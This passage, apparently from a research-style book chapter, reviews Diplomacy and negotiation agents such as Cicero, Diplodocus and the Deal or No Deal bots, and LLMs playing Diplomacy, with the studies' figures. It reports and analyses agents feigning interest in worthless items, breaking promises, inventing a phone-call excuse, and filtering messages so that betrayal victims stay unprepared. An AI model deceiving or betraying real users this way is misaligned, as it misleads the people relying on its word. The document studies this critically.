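The same problem can't arise when two players have exactly opposed interests. If v is France's score at equilibrium, France's equilibrium policy guarantees it at least v against any opponent, and Austria's holds any opponent to at most v. Both guarantees apply even if France and Austria learned their policies in separate training runs, so France gets exactly v. A learner that approaches an equilibrium by playing itself therefore doesn't need information about its human opponents' habits in a two-player game, but it does with seven players, because much of its score depends on other people's willingness to cooperate with it.

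Starting from human games helps with this only if training preserves what the agent learned from them. Bakhtin and colleagues also ran self-play from networks that had imitated people. In the best version, the original imitator kept proposing the moves throughout training. This agent averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. When they also let the proposals change during training, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%. Further training made the agent worse at playing with human-like partners, much as self-play made DipNet's help less useful.

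### A price on unusual moves

Human-regularised training tries to prevent this drift. In the version by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, each player maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy and τ is an imitation model's estimate of what people would do. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the moves the player makes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for playing unlike a human.

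At the best policy, the player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. This means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move a, where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Rearranging gives the rule

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

so the probability of a move is proportional to its human frequency times the exponential of its value divided by λ. The algorithm approaches this rule over many rounds of calculation, with an extra smoothing term that shrinks towards zero.

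Suppose human players in some position betray an ally 5% of the time, and betrayal is worth 0.1 more than loyalty (ten percentage points of the prize). With λ = 0.1, betrayal has a weight of 0.05 × e¹, or 0.136, and loyalty has a weight of 0.95, so the agent betrays with probability 0.136/(0.136 + 0.95), about 12.5%. With λ = 0.01, e¹ becomes e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability rises to 99.9%. The next table adds a larger λ and a case where betrayal loses 0.1.

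| λ | Probability of a betrayal that gains 0.1 | Probability of a betrayal that loses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.0002% |

When λ is large, the agent keeps human habits almost regardless of what they earn, including betrayals that harm the agent itself. When λ is small, the agent chooses mostly by payoff, and in this example the profitable betrayal becomes more likely than loyalty once λ falls below about 0.034. Developers can therefore make the same agent mostly loyal or almost always treacherous by changing λ, without changing its human data or the score it is trying to raise.

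The agent needs a larger gain or a smaller λ to choose moves that people rarely make. If only one person in a million would try a move that gains 0.1, an agent with λ = 0.01 makes it about 2% of the time. If people never make the move, the rule gives it a probability of zero, however much it would gain.

Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train an agent called Diplodocus. Other players may follow human habits closely or loosely, so when it plans, Diplodocus treats each player as having one of several values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1. It chooses its own first-turn move with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's. After that it uses 0.0001, and at that value the betrayal in the example needs to gain only 0.0003 to become more likely than loyalty.

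The rule therefore does little to restrain Diplodocus's own moves. Human games influence it mainly through its predictions of other players' moves and through the value it assigns to each position, which it learned in self-play among more or less human-like players. When Bakhtin and colleagues applied the same planning method to networks that had only imitated people, it did no better than planning without the penalty, but it did do better when the penalty was part of training. Cicero, which plays the full game with messages, plans in a similar way.

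AlphaStar's training used the same kind of penalty, but its purpose was to help the agent explore. StarCraft opponents had no need to cooperate with the agent. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes an earlier Diplomacy method that was also meant to limit drift from human conventions during self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the method beat pure imitation but was weaker than agents that plan ahead.

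To compare training methods, researchers placed agents with the same kind of network in Diplomacy games with a mixed group of human-like agents. An equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%.

| What human games contributed to training | Agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | DORA | 13% |
| A starting point | DNVI | 15% |
| A starting point and the moves to consider | DNVI-NPU | 20% |
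| Six human-like opponents to beat | BRBot | 18% |
| A continuing penalty for leaving human play | Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| The same penalty, with a lower minimum price | Diplodocus-Low | 29% |

As with AlphaStar, keeping the agent close to human play throughout training improved results far more than only starting from human play, which added little. The agents also differed in other ways, such as how they searched for new moves, so the human data doesn't account for the whole difference in scores. But the gap between DNVI and either Diplodocus agent is far larger than the measurement error of about one point.

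Bakhtin and colleagues then tested four of the agents against people. Each agent played 50 games, each against six humans who knew an AI was playing but not which power it controlled. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to collude. Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo rating, Diplodocus-Low the third highest and DORA the 32nd.

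The standard errors were three or four points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. This matters because BRBot was trained to score as highly as possible against imitators of people, with no penalty for unusual moves, and it scored ten points higher than DORA. An agent may therefore gain more from knowing how people play than from playing like them.

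Language models are another way to bring human knowledge into the game. *DipLLM* fine-tuned one to choose orders unit by unit, because a whole turn has too many possible combinations of orders to learn from. Before fine-tuning, the model playing England gave low probability to the most important opening moves, so whatever it had read about Diplomacy was evidently not enough to make it open well. Fine-tuning moved its openings towards those of an equilibrium policy. The paper also describes a game in which the fine-tuned model feinted in one place and attacked in another. A feint can be deception without words, but the moves alone don't show whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, or whether it learned to feint from text or from training on the game.

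### Whom to attack and whom to spare

Scores are a poor measure of how an agent treats its neighbours, so Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review games from the tournament. Each expert received seven games from each of the four agents, with the agents' names hidden.

All three thought DORA was weak, and they mostly criticized its choice of enemies. One wrote that it had a habit of "attacking too many people at once" without considering that this would turn them against it. Another said it started fights it had no good reason to start and failed to cooperate with its neighbours. In a game as France, it attacked Italy, its only ally.

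DORA may look more aggressive than an agent that learned from people because it misjudges how people respond to attacks. According to one of the experts, it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness, and in a game as Turkey it repeatedly expected Russia not to attack. DORA trained only against copies of itself, which retaliate only when they calculate that it will raise their score. People may retaliate even when it hurts their own position. An attack that was safe in training can therefore start a war in a game with humans, though DORA's motive is the same in both cases, to raise its score.

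Human anger thus serves the same purpose as the programmed sanctions in the experiments with contracts, and an agent can learn from records of human games that betrayal hurts the betrayer. But agents that see only the last turn's orders, such as DipNet and SearchBot, can't learn much about grudges that last for years of game time.

Diplodocus-High showed some of the restraint that DORA lacked. One expert praised it for letting weak allies survive when its units were next to them and could easily have taken their centres. Another expert found Diplodocus-Low exceptional except that it was too ready to gamble on attacks. Both versions used the same low λ when choosing moves in the tournament, so the difference probably came from training. Diplodocus-High was trained with a higher minimum penalty for departing from human play, against opponents that all had the same minimum.

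This evidence is thin because it rests on the impressions of three experts, who saw different games and disagreed. The one who praised Diplodocus-High's restraint also saw it fight every other player in other games, and a second expert thought it was "very much in it for itself". Bakhtin and colleagues didn't count attacks on allies or compare how often each agent passed up an easy capture. Either measure would test restraint better than the experts' impressions.

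An agent can learn from human data how to exploit trust as well as how to earn it, so friendly moves are not reliable evidence that it will cooperate. BRBot constantly supported other powers' units, signalling to everyone that it wanted to be an ally, but it still attacked when it had an opportunity. One expert found this "a little duplicitous". BRBot had learned to beat agents that imitated people, and friendly signals may have helped it against them whether or not it went on to cooperate.

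DORA learned to conquer without human games, so the drive to take centres doesn't depend on them. Learning from people changed which arrangements an agent expected its allies to follow, which neighbours it attacked and how long it waited. Some of that restraint may be a copied habit, and some may be good strategy among people who punish betrayal. Researchers could test this by retraining an agent like Diplodocus-High, with the same penalty for departing from human play, among neighbours who never retaliate. It would start taking its weak allies' centres if it had spared them for strategic reasons, but would still tend to leave them alone if it had picked up the habit from people.

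## Lying and betrayal in agents trained to negotiate

BRBot could not send messages, so constantly supporting its neighbours in Diplomacy was about as close as it could come to making a false promise. An agent that negotiates in English can promise a specific move and then make a different one. If it learned to talk by imitating people and to act by pursuing a reward, either kind of training could have caused the lie.

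### Haggling over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to bargain in writing. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and exchange messages about how to divide them. Each player values the items differently and can't see the other's values. For each player, the values total 10 points. If the players fail to agree, or record different deals at the end, both score zero.

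Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between paid online workers and trained a network to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they tried two ways to make it pursue points. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the agent bargained with a fixed copy of the imitator and received its own score as the reward. They mixed in further imitation to keep its English recognisable. The second was planning, in which the agent drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated the rest of the conversation five times per candidate, and sent the one with the highest average score.

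In one conversation, an agent with both additions valued its two hats at five points each and everything else at nothing. It first offered its human partner the only ball in exchange for the rest, including four books. When the partner refused, the agent asked for only the hats. The partner accepted, and the agent scored 10 points, its maximum, while the human scored 6. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of agents pretending to want an item that was worthless to them and later conceding it. They concluded that the agents had learned to deceive without any human design, "simply by trying to achieve their goals."

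Lewis and colleagues also had a reason to attribute the deception to the reward rather than the data. The workers were generally honest, so an imitator should give a deceptive message a low probability, while a planner will choose it if it leads to more points. But the planner could only choose among messages the language model drafted, so the human data still determined its options. The workers may also have bluffed more than Lewis and colleagues assumed. In the hats conversation, the human turned down the ball by writing that it would bring them nothing, though it was worth two points.

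The hats conversation is weaker evidence than it first appears. If the partner had accepted the opening offer, the agent would have scored the same 10 points, because the books were worth nothing to it. The agent may have asked for them to make a later concession look generous, or because people often open by asking for nearly everything and doing the same had no downside. Counting how often the workers, the imitator and the reward-trained agents each asked for items they didn't value could show which, but Lewis and colleagues don't report such a count.

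Another habit probably depended on both the training data and the reward. The agents sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed their human partners. In the workers' conversations, these words usually came at the end, and the other person rarely kept bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had therefore learned to predict that such words would get an offer accepted. If so, the agents were misusing a convention that people had mostly used honestly.

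The table shows how the agents did against people, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Agent's score | Human's score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both additions outscored its human partners but did no better than the plain imitator had, because so many of its negotiations failed. Against the imitator, it reached a deal 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points. People often took no points rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and training with the simulated partner hadn't prepared the agent for that. DORA made a similar mistake by playing as if humans would not retaliate.

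### How Cicero decides what to say

Five years later the same company, by then called Meta, built Cicero, an agent for Diplomacy with messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 anonymous online games with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the prize, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The researchers did not tell the opponents that they were playing against an AI.

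Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on internet text and then on nearly 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. A model that only imitated those messages would also imitate the lies in them. The researchers therefore made each message depend on an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might ask for that support.

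To teach the model this connection, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) needed an intent for every human message in the data. They couldn't use the moves the players went on to make, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans. Instead, as they describe in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, they trained a second model to predict moves from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns that seemed most likely to involve a lie. To find those turns, they estimated how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one. The second model then labelled every message with the moves it implied. If a player had promised support and then attacked, the label would ideally be support. This let Cicero learn how to describe its actual plans, even from messages in which players had lied.

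A separate part of the system, the planner, produces the plan. It uses the board and Cicero's conversations to predict what every other power will do, with the same kind of penalty for departing from human play that Diplodocus used. It then picks the moves with the best expected score for Cicero, with a slight preference for moves that fit the conversation. It proposes the move that helps Cicero most among those the other player seems likely to accept. The planner runs again every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

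Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. Some look for nonsense, and one looks for messages that don't fit Cicero's plan. Another is needed because a player who honestly announces an attack gives the victim time to prepare. When the choice of message appears to matter, Cicero drafts eight and estimates how each would change the recipient's next moves. It discards the three that are worst for its own plan and picks at random from the rest. All eight are based on Cicero's real plan, but the filter favours those that leave a victim unprepared. Expected score therefore affects what Cicero tells people as well as where it moves.

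### Where a false statement can come from

An honest message can become false simply because the sender's plan changes. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, has just offered England a truce. Cicero pulls its fleet back if England accepts, but if England sends a hostile reply, Cicero uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh, even though the offer was sincere when Cicero made it.

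A message can also contradict Cicero's current plan. When experts reviewed unfiltered messages from 126 positions, they judged 93% to be consistent with the plan. The filter for mismatches caught about 65% of the messages it was meant to stop, though the test set contained only 20 of them. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later told Italy that it wasn't a fan of the move. The second message looks more like a mistake than a scheme, since Cicero had nothing obvious to gain from confusing an ally.

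Intents describe only moves, so the language model fills in everything else based on what people tend to write. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Cicero went offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues note that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But the planner doesn't deal with phone calls or girlfriends, so the excuse almost certainly came from human messages. Brown and colleagues knew that the model invented personal details, so they blocked about 100 words and phrases associated with them, including "timezone" and "internet".

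Cicero's promises about later turns are less closely tied to its plans than its promises about the current turn. Its planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and its intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people. If Cicero promises to stay out of Burgundy next year, it is describing what a human player in its position might do. The promise can't be sincere in the ordinary sense, because the planner hasn't yet chosen moves for that year, but there is no hidden plan to break it either.

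### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners," but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Vice presented Cicero as an AI that had learned not to lie. Park and colleagues then went through the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar." When their survey appeared in Patterns in 2024, Courthouse News quoted Peter Park saying that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception."

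Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. In a public question session, Meta's developers wrote as MetaAI_Official that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but that "it does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents." A pattern of sincere promises that Cicero later breaks could be deception under Park and colleagues' definition, but not under one that requires an intent to mislead.

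However, Park and colleagues also claim that Cicero engaged in premeditated deception, which the developers' account would rule out. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its plans, because it approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

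Cicero's planner probably could not have devised this scheme. The planner chooses moves for the current turn, and the filter scores messages one at a time. Neither searches for a series of messages that would first reassure England and then send Germany in. Cicero also used a separate machine for its conversation with each player so that it could reply quickly. According to Brown and colleagues, these machines worked independently, and their messages could lag slightly behind the other conversations. The machines writing to England and Germany may therefore have been working from different plans.

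The promise to England also depended on whether somebody attacked, and a list of orders can't express that condition. The language model may have added the kind of reassurance that human players give before a betrayal. If so, the filter for messages expected to lower the agent's score could have let the promise through or even favoured it, because a reassured England is less likely to defend itself. On this account, the false promise came from human data, and the expected score helped to select it.

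These possibilities mean that the order of the messages can't prove premeditation, but they don't make the promise honest, and England was misled in any case. Cicero computes an intent for each message, so a log of the intents, unlike the transcript alone, would show whether it was planning to help England when it wrote to England.

In another example, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to make easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The attack fits the developers' account, since the planner predicts other players' moves and may have predicted a Russian attack. But Cicero's answer isn't good evidence that it did, because the language model that wrote the answer receives the conversation, the board, recent orders and the current intent, but no record of why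 the planner chose an earlier move. Players accused of betrayal often say they struck first in self-defence, and Cicero could have given this answer whether or not it was true.

Park and colleagues are right that Cicero's partners could not rely on its word, but their examples don't show that it planned its betrayals in advance. "Largely honest" reasonably describes how well Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them, but the phrase is misleading about how Cicero treated its allies, who needed to know what it would do at the end of the turn.

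### Comparing promises with moves

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often Cicero misled people and whether it did so more than human players. A few striking examples can't establish either. They used 24 new games, each with two to four paid human players who knew they would face an AI. Copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The humans and Cicero sent 27,665 messages in total.

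To compare what players said with what they did, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to translate messages into a structured description of who would move or support what. They recorded a broken commitment when a player had agreed to a move that was missing from its final orders. They also recorded players' planned moves before each negotiation began, and counted a suggestion as successful persuasion if it led the recipient to adopt a move it hadn't already planned.

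| Sender and recipient | Messages | Commitments detected as broken | As a share of messages | Share of persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its commitments to humans about half as often per message as humans broke theirs to each other, but it sent nearly twice as many messages as a human player. Per game, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments and a human player about 1.4. For a partner who cares about how many times a player lets them down, the difference is therefore much smaller than the per-message rates suggest.

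The detector also makes many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages that experts had checked, it flagged 39, of which 19 were false alarms, and it missed 8 real cases. False alarms should increase with the number of messages, so they probably inflate Cicero's total more than the humans'. The missed cases are a bigger problem for settling the dispute. The detector looks for specific moves and checks back only as far as the previous message, so it can't catch false offers of alliance or betrayals that develop over a long conversation, which make up most of Park and colleagues' examples.

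A low rate of broken commitments also does not imply a low rate of lying. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) measured human lying more directly. They collected 17,289 Diplomacy messages and had each sender mark whether the message was meant to be truthful and each recipient mark whether it seemed truthful.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method with a slightly broader definition of a lie. Their human players marked 318 of the 7,395 messages they sent, or 4.3%, as lies. Of these, 273 went to Cicero (about 5.3% of the messages it received from them) and 45 went to other humans (about 2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues think the players lied to Cicero more because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

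Players and experts rarely agreed on which messages were lies. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, experts identified 16 as lies, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. The senders had also marked 72 others that the experts had not. In one game, the human playing England wrote that the army in London was holding, marked this as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. People change their plans after sincere promises too, so the developers' explanation for Cicero's behaviour can't be dismissed as an excuse.

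Cicero's messages have no sender's label, but Cicero does have a plan when it writes them. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged thousands of initial intents from Cicero and the human players and used them to measure persuasion. Comparing each Cicero message with the plan behind it would come closer to measuring lies than comparing it with Cicero's final moves. This method would still exclude promises about later turns, for which Cicero had no real plan.

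The recipients were poor at detecting lies. They thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans, although Cicero broke fewer commitments per message. Among the messages between humans, recipients correctly identified only five lies. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), members of the same group use counterfactual reinforcement learning, which considers how a game might go under different choices, to detect deceptive proposals in Diplomacy. The method is meant to help players who haven't learned, as skilled players have, to notice when an offer sounds too good to be true.

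### What Cicero's victories depended on

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Park and colleagues had argued that repeated deception helped it to a large victory in the game with the North Sea promise. If its messages were a major part of its strength, it should have held less territory without them. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could communicate, using ordinary English, only the content about moves, or random messages from old games.

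The type of message made almost no difference. Passing on only the content about moves worked best, but it gained just 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero wins through strategy rather than communication. Its low success at persuading people supports this conclusion.

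Messages mattered little in the 180 games, but they may matter more against humans, because every opponent in those games was a copy of Cicero, which is hard to persuade. Brown and colleagues found that agents that imitated human play were very responsive to messages, and that silent agents did badly against them. They also found that Cicero coordinated better with other powers after talking to them than it would have with the orders it had planned beforehand. We can't tell how much Cicero's false promises helped it, or whether its honest ones helped more, without an experiment in which people play against a Cicero that can't speak freely.

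Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, took a harsher view of Cicero's messages. According to Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he said they were "things a Diplomacy player has said before" and didn't reflect what Cicero was doing. That describes the phone call well, but it is too strong as a general account, because experts found most of Cicero's messages consistent with its plans. The human data mattered more when Cicero talked about things its plans didn't cover.

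### Why an honest planner still betrays

Even if every message had matched Cicero's plan, it would still have broken promises. After each message, the planner chooses moves again, looking for the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log(probability of the moves given the conversation)

As in Diplodocus, the probability is an imitation model's estimate of what people would do, but here the estimate also depends on the conversation. If most people keep a promise like the one Cicero has just made, this term favours keeping it. The promise otherwise has no special status in the calculation.

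The preference is weak. Suppose the imitation model expects 95% of players to keep a certain promise and 5% to break it. The difference between the two logarithms is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which adds 0.0088 to the value of keeping the promise. Cicero will therefore betray its partner if doing so raises its expected score by more than about 0.9% of the prize. If only 1% of players would break the promise, the threshold rises to about 1.4%.

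These amounts are small for Diplomacy. Cicero's games used sum-of-squares scoring, and in the earlier example of a three-way draw, capturing one centre raised the leader's share by 6 points. The calculation also depends on the human records. If players in a similar position had broken their word half the time, the second term would give Cicero no reason to keep its promise.

The planner also leaves out much of the harm a betrayal can do to the betrayer. It estimates the value of a position from the board and recent orders, without reading the conversation. Attacking an ally who was promised peace can therefore lead to a position with the same estimated value as making the same attack on an open enemy, even though the ally may spend years of the game taking revenge. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect its relationships during a game.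 Players in the league also couldn't see each other's usernames, so a victim would have had trouble recognising Cicero in the next game.

Suppose Cicero promises Italy that it will leave Venice alone, and plans to keep the promise. Russia then offers to help attack Italy, which makes taking Venice worth 3 points more than keeping the promise, so the planner switches to the attack. If Cicero writes to Italy again, the filter that removes messages likely to hurt Cicero's position will tend to discard any draft that gives the attack away, and Italy will go on believing the promise. The promise was not deceptive, because Cicero planned to keep it when it was made, but friendly messages sent after the switch could be, if they were meant to keep Italy from finding out.

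A survey with the same short title as Park's, *AI Deception* (2025), argues that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when external conditions trigger deception. Cicero's behavior suggests that the incentive to win can produce different conduct depending on how developers build the system. Meta's researchers linked Cicero's messages to its plans, which made outright lies about the current turn less likely, and it still scored twice as much as its opponents. They did much less to link its plans to its earlier messages, so the incentive to win had more influence on whether later plans matched what Cicero had said.

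With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.003, keeping the promise that 95% of people keep would be worth 29 points, and Cicero would hardly ever break it. But Cicero would also become predictable to anyone who wanted to exploit it and would copy more of people's bad moves. A more precise remedy would be to hold Cicero only to the moves it has explicitly promised.

Punishment by other players might not be enough to change Cicero's behaviour. The learned deviator that Kramár and colleagues tested against sanctions kept nearly all its contracts, but only after the researchers had tuned it in games where other players punished breaches. Cicero's planner would keep underestimating how much betrayal hurt its own prospects, however often its neighbours retaliated, unless further training taught it to account for broken promises.

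## General-purpose language models in Diplomacy and hidden-role games

Cicero's developers trained it on human Diplomacy games and built a planner for the board. A general-purpose language model was not trained to play Diplomacy and has no such planner, so how it treats its neighbours must come from the objective in its prompt, the position on the board, or habits from training for other purposes.

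In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any general-purpose language model play the full game, including the messages between players. The software describes the board in text and lists the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres the player doesn't own. The models exchange messages before they submit orders. Each one then writes a private summary of the talks and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

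In the main comparison, the tested model always played France, and Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six powers. Most games had room for about 25 years of play, and each tested model played 20 of them. Duffy and colleagues scored France by the formula

years survived + supply centres + years left over after a win

so it gets 35 for reaching 1925 with ten centres, and 53 for winning in 1915 with 18. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6. Mistral-Small averaged 31.1, about what France would get by surviving with six centres. Scores tended to rise with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers (a correlation of 0.65).

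### Models that mostly stood still

In early games the models were too passive to win. Mistral-Small used 58.9% of its orders to hold units in place, and many other small models also held more than half the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times.

| Instructions | Mistral-Small's holds |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Support your own attacks first, then your allies' | 45.8% |
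| Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even a failed attack ties down enemies | 40.8% |
| Holding never wins, and every turn must have centres to capture | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small also changed. When it played France with the last set of instructions, it captured nearly twice as many centres as before and won nine games out of ten, up from three out of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in fifty such comparisons.

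The original instructions were probably not neutral, which weakens the case that the models were peaceful until told to fight. Duffy and colleagues call their baseline prompts minimal, yet the standard prompt in their appendix sets the goal of "world domination by controlling 18 supply centers" and advises the player to "Expand aggressively". Another baseline prompt describes holds as mostly wasted. If Mistral-Small had these prompts when it held 58.9% of the time, it was failing to follow instructions to play aggressively.

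Some of the holds may not have been decisions. When a model answered too late or in the wrong format, the software let it try again and, if that failed, ordered its units to hold. Duffy and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen little Diplomacy strategy in training. In a separate test on single turns, Devstral-Small gave more valid and successful orders when the prompt left out its previous ones, because models tended to be influenced by their earlier orders. A model may therefore hold in autumn simply because it held in spring.

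The last set of instructions also taught the models how to play by including more examples of support orders, and the models' attacks succeeded more often with each revision of the instructions. The rise in Devstral-Small's wins therefore reflects both a greater willingness to attack and greater skill at it. A researcher could separate the two by testing the added examples and the warlike language one at a time.

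Stronger models ordered their units to hold less often, which fits the argument that expansion helps players win and that better players notice this. According to Duffy's article for Every, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, aggressive instructions turned GPT-5 from "a patsy into a formidable contender", while Claude Sonnet 4 did well without them. The same instruction can thus affect one model much more than another, and a test with only one prompt may miss this.

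### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues had four models play eight games each and used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether they kept their promises. GPT-4o first read France's messages and sorted the promises in them into four types: defence (mainly non-aggression pacts), neutrality, joint attack, and support for another power's units. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared that promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

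On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The table gives the rate for each type of promise.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

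Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates. They suggest that the models accounted for the strategic disadvantage of keeping a promise, keeping the easy ones and breaking those that would most limit their options.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that promises of support are harder to keep than promises of neutrality. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and Mistral-Small often did nothing. Keeping a promise of support requires a correct order for the right unit on the right turn, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of these models' orders as invalid. Invalid orders alone are too few to explain a rate of 76%, but supporting an ally is harder than most orders. The prompt listed a player's possible moves and the ways it could support its own units, but not the ways it could support another player's. It also warned each model that it would not see the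 full record of the negotiations when it wrote its orders, so a promise that the model left out of its private summary could have been lost.

The judge adds errors of its own. It counted suggestions beginning with "Let's" as promises, along with conditional offers. If France offers to support an Italian attack and Italy never attacks, France has broken nothing, but the second judge might have decided otherwise. When Duffy and colleagues compared three judges on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

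κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of 68%, because (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The judges' agreement was therefore halfway between chance and perfect. All three judges were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that GPT-4o was consistent, not that its judgments were correct.

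The difference between Kimi-K2 and Gemini is harder to dismiss. Kimi-K2 proposed more joint attacks, a kind of promise that models often broke, but this accounts for little of the gap. If Kimi-K2 had made the four types of promise in the same proportions as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. The widest gap is in promises of defence, which Kimi-K2 broke at more than twice Gemini's rate. Breaking a non-aggression pact usually takes an attack, and a player is less likely to attack by accident than to forget a support order. Non-aggression pacts therefore provide the best evidence in the table of a willingness to turn on a partner, though they made up only 13% of Kimi-K2's promises.

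One of Kimi-K2's games shows this willingness. Kimi-K2, playing France, told Devstral-Small's Italy to pull back two armies or lose Venice and Trieste, and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps if Italy complied. Italy gave way completely. France invaded about a year and a half later, and noted in its diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy. The threat was an act of dominance, and the invasion was plainly deliberate. It is less certain that the offer was a lie, because the diary entry appears to explain the attack, not what France intended when it made the offer.

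Data from the software could have answered that question. After each round of talks, it asked every model to write down the moves it had agreed to "and whether you intend to fulfil them." Comparing these statements with the messages would separate lies from forgotten promises and changes of plan. Shi and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their repeated games. Where models broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in their private plans. In the single-round games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by contrast, when most of the nine models tested broke promises, their reasoning usually showed no sign that they had noticed. Both patterns could be present in Duffy's games, and they would lead to the same final orders.

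### Does talking restrain conquest?

Most players became less popular as their armies grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it was large. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether its friendships were holding it back, since a player may be reluctant to take territory from an ally. They compared o3 with Kimi-K2 again, this time without messages. In the full game, o3 had beaten Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79), but without messages it won by 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

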